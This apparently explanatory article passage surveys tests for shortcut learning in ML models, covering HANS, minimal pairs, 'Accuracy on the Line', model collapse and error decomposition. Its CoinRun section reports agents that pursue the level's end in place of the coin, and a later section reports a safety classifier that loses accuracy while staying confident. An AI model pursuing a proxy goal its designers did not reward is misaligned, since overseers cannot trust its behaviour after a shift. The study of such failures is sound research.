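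HANS, a reversed-shortcut test for language, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other. A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other gets these pairs wrong. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which copies of BERT with different random seeds scored about the same on MultiNLI but varied widely on HANS.

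This kind of test covers only shortcuts that someone has thought of, and the edits themselves can cause errors. Replacing the background with a grey rectangle produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. Pasted objects can look different from real ones, as the coloured patches may have in the skin-lesion experiment. A useful control is to test a network trained without the shortcut on the same edited images. If its accuracy also falls, the edit is partly responsible for the errors.

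### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known example of the same problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In 2018, OpenAI researchers introduced the platform game CoinRun to study how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates each level. The agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin at the right end.

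An agent can earn full reward in this game by going to the coin or by going to the end of the level. The coin is always at the end in training, so both strategies lead to the same actions and reward. Testing the agent on new levels doesn't reveal which strategy it learned, because the same program generates those levels and also puts the coin at the end.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random positions. The agents still cleared the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills after the shift but uses them for something other than what the designers rewarded. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common, similar to how a few exceptions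 to a shortcut can help a classifier.

The test keeps the agent and the obstacles the same and changes only the coin's position. The score should be how often the agent collects the coin on levels where going to the coin and heading for the end require different paths. Otherwise, an agent heading for the end could collect the coin by accident. Even a perfect score would not rule out other strategies, such as going to any object of the coin's colour.

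### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. For the bird classifier, it could be a photograph of a waterbird and one of a landbird, with the same background, lighting and pose. For a language model, it could be "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but describe different events.

The score should count pairs in which both answers are correct, as in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, as well as single answers. A model that ignores the feature then gets no credit for pairs. If a model answers 80% of the individual questions correctly, its pair score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on whether its errors fall in different pairs or the same ones. The photographs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* were not true minimal pairs, since they were similar only in CLIP's encoding and often differed in many ways.

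Minimal pairs can also test a model that doesn't return labels. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one with a single error. A language model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because the two sentences are nearly identical, most of what affects their probabilities is the same for both.

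Some pairs should receive the same answer, such as D'Amour and colleagues' sentences about a doctor who is a man or a woman. A model needs to be tested on both kinds of pair, because a model that changes its answer after every small edit would pass every pair that should get different answers and fail every pair that should get the same one.

For an encoder without a readout, researchers can directly compare the vectors for the two inputs in a minimal pair, and fit a probe if the vectors are close but not identical. Minimal pairs take a lot of work because someone has to make or check each one, and researchers learn little from them about features that nobody included. Searching for different inputs whose vectors coincide can suggest which features to include.

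### New classes

Researchers can test whether a classifier has merged kinds of input that its labels don't distinguish, such as sparrows and finches. They freeze the representation, fit a linear probe to new labels that separate those kinds, and score the probe on new images. Ordinary test accuracy is an unreliable substitute, as the results from Chou and colleagues' networks show.

The choice of layer affects the result. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often much more useful than the last one when the data distribution shifts. A readout fitted to an earlier layer without data from the new distribution often did about as well as a last-layer readout fitted with such data. A poor result at the last layer therefore doesn't show that the whole network lacks the feature, and researchers should probe several layers before retraining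 the network.

### Does ordinary accuracy already predict the result?

Researchers can also test a network on data from a new source, such as another hospital. The task stays the same, but the lighting, equipment and mix of cases may all change at once. This test is closer to real use than one with edited images, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it. A good score doesn't show that the network avoids shortcuts either, since a shortcut may also work at the new source. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, challenge the assumption that such evaluations capture the failures a model would have in use.

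A stronger objection is that special tests may be unnecessary. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data from the original source and from a new one. On several datasets the two were almost perfectly related. The relationship is a straight line after a probit transform, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

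$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the two datasets. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy has 78% accuracy on the new data, and a model with 95% ordinary accuracy has 87%. The next table gives the share of the variation that the line explained.

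| Original data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

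This is strong evidence that ordinary accuracy is often a good way to choose between models. Testing on new data is still necessary, because $a$ and $b$ are unknown until some models have been tested there. Even a model at the top of the line can fall far short of what its users need. The models also varied widely in quality, and some had trained on 1% of the data. The line may be less useful for comparing two good models with nearly the same accuracy, as was the case with pretraining loss.

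Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The Camelyon17 dataset is used to test whether models can detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship.

Sometimes higher accuracy on ordinary test data goes with lower accuracy after the data shifts. Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained each one's readout with ten random seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together after the same amount of retraining, because the networks differed more from one another than they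 changed during retraining. Teney and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such trade-offs by sampling too narrow a range of models.

They found the same trade-off to some extent on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. A developer who picks the training step with the highest ordinary validation accuracy could therefore discard a better version of the same model. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the relationship. This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' finding that classifiers use noise to fit exceptions.

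An average over the new data can also hide a reversal. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for subsets of the new data on which the line does not hold. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital.

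Average accuracy on the new patients can rise even when accuracy falls for most of them. Suppose that for each point a model gains in ordinary accuracy, it loses one point on 75% of the new patients and gains four points on the other 25%. Its average on the new patients still rises by a quarter of a point. A search for such subsets will find some by chance, but Salaudeen and colleagues report that theirs were coherent in content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

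### A line made of failed models

A high $R^2$ can even result from failure. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether people in the United States earn more than $50,000 a year. They turned each person's record into a sentence and used a language model to convert the sentence into a vector, called a text embedding. They trained the classifiers on data from California and tested them on data from other places, such as Alabama and Puerto Rico.

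Many of the classifiers gave the same answer for every person, which Mattioli and colleagues call model collapse. The term refers to the predictions, so the embeddings may still have differed from person to person. In one set of models tested on Puerto Rico, 61.58% had collapsed on both the Californian and the Puerto Rican data.

All models that give the same constant answer have the same accuracy, so they sit at a single point on the plot. This can produce a high $R^2$ even if the two accuracies are unrelated among the other models. Suppose half the models sit at one point and the other half form a cloud whose centre is 10 percentage points away on each axis, with a standard deviation of 2 points on each axis and no correlation between the two accuracies. $R^2$ is zero within the cloud but 0.86 for all the models together. The fitted line reflects the gap between the failed models and the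 working ones, so it doesn't help in choosing among the working ones.

Accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. Most people in the Puerto Rican data earned less than $50,000, so models that always predicted an income below that amount appeared to be among the best. Counting how often each model gave each answer would have immediately shown which ones did this.

### Confidence as a warning

Developers usually have no labels to check a deployed model's answers against, so they may watch its confidence instead. This works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. In the two-entry example, the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of 99.97% when the shortcut reversed.

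Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a similar failure in a safety classifier. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then changed the embeddings slightly to imitate an update to the language model, without retraining the classifier. Its AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of its wrong answers, 72% had a confidence above 0.8.

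The formula for the classifier's score explains why confidence can stay high. If noise $\varepsilon$ changes the embedding $h$, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \varepsilon) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \varepsilon$$

Random noise can change the network's answer without lowering its confidence, because the answer depends on the sign of the score and confidence depends on its size.

The size of the shift is less clear. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise implies about 31 degrees, because it applies a magnitude of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, which adds up to about 0.6 of the embedding's length. Their estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio also implies that noise of this size would flip a typical answer only about 5% of the time, so something else in the set-up probably contributed to the fall to chance. The researchers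 also simulated the shifts, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The experiment is good evidence that confidence can stay high when a classifier has stopped working, but weak evidence about how often an update would cause this.

Agreement between models can predict accuracy better than confidence does. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ways to predict accuracy on shifted data without labels. On two shifted image collections, confidence no longer matched accuracy, but predictions based on how often separately trained models gave the same answer still ranked the models nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. However, if all the models rely on the same shortcut, as Shah and colleagues' networks did, they will agree on the same wrong answers.

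### From a failed test to its cause

When accuracy drops on data from a new source, developers need to know whether to retrain the readout or the whole network. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the error using four measurements on the same frozen representation:

- $E_0$ is the original readout's error on the training sources.
- $E_1$ is the error on the new source of the best readout for that source alone.
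- $E_2$ is the error on the new source of one readout fitted to the training and new sources together.
- $E_3$ is the original readout's error on the new source.

The error on the new source is then

$$E_3 = E_0 + (E_1 - E_0) + (E_2 - E_1) + (E_3 - E_2)$$

For example, suppose the four errors are 2%, 5%, 9% and 30%. Of the 30 points, 2 were already there in training, and 3 come from classes that no linear readout can separate at the new source. Another 4 arise because the two sources need different readouts. The remaining 21 come from using the original readout when a better one exists for both sources, so retraining the readout would be the first thing to try.

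Galstyan and colleagues found that the causes of error on new sources differed between datasets. In one experiment, each of three digits had its own colour, and the colours changed with every new source. The error on new sources was usually above 80%, worse than guessing, although a readout fitted to those sources separated the digits almost perfectly. On Camelyon17, the largest part of the better models' error arose because the representation itself didn't separate the classes well at the new hospital.

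Their results also show that one shifted test set can be a poor substitute for another. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the hospital used for validation was almost uncorrelated with accuracy at the hospital used for the final test.

### Which test finds which failure

In the table, "yes" means the test normally reveals the failure if it covers the relevant feature. "Sometimes" means whether it does depends on the data. A dash means the test needs a readout, which a self-supervised encoder doesn't have. For the agent, reward takes the place of loss and accuracy, and the moved coin counts as a changed shortcut.

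| Failure | Training loss | Validation accuracy | Effective rank | Linear probe | Subgroup accuracy | Reversed shortcut | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training labels | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors on a rare group | No | Barely | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Core feature encoded but outweighed | No | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
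| Core feature missing from the representation | No | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-supervised encoder with nearly constant output | No | – | Sometimes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Self-supervised encoder using few directions | No | – | Yes | Sometimes | – | – | Sometimes |
| Differences within a class lost | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A few different inputs with the same vector | No | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes |
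| Agent heading for the end instead of the coin | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If a network encodes a core feature but its readout gives more weight to other features, a linear probe for the core feature succeeds and so doesn't reveal the problem. Once the network has failed another test, the probe's success points to the readout as the cause. Testing for differences within a class, with either a probe or minimal pairs, requires finer labels than the original task had.

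A sensible order starts with the cheapest tests and leaves the probe until there is a failure to explain:

1. Check training loss and validation accuracy, and count how often the model gives each answer. This finds failed training, memorisation and constant predictions.
2. Compute effective rank and the share of the representation that varies between inputs. Neither needs labels. Both matter most for self-supervised encoders, whose loss can be low after a collapse.
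3. Measure accuracy on every group with a known label, then on groups that a program finds. Confirm the worst ones on new images.
4. Remove and reverse each suspected shortcut. The errors from the previous step often suggest what to change.
5. Write minimal pairs for the distinctions that matter most in use, and search for coinciding pairs to find others.
6. When a test fails, fit a linear probe to new, balanced data at several layers. If it succeeds at the last layer, retrain the readout. If it succeeds only at an earlier layer, build the readout there. If it fails everywhere, train the network further on data that separate the feature from the shortcut.
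7. Label a sample from the place where people will use the model and measure accuracy on it. Repeat this after every update to the model or to anything that supplies its inputs.
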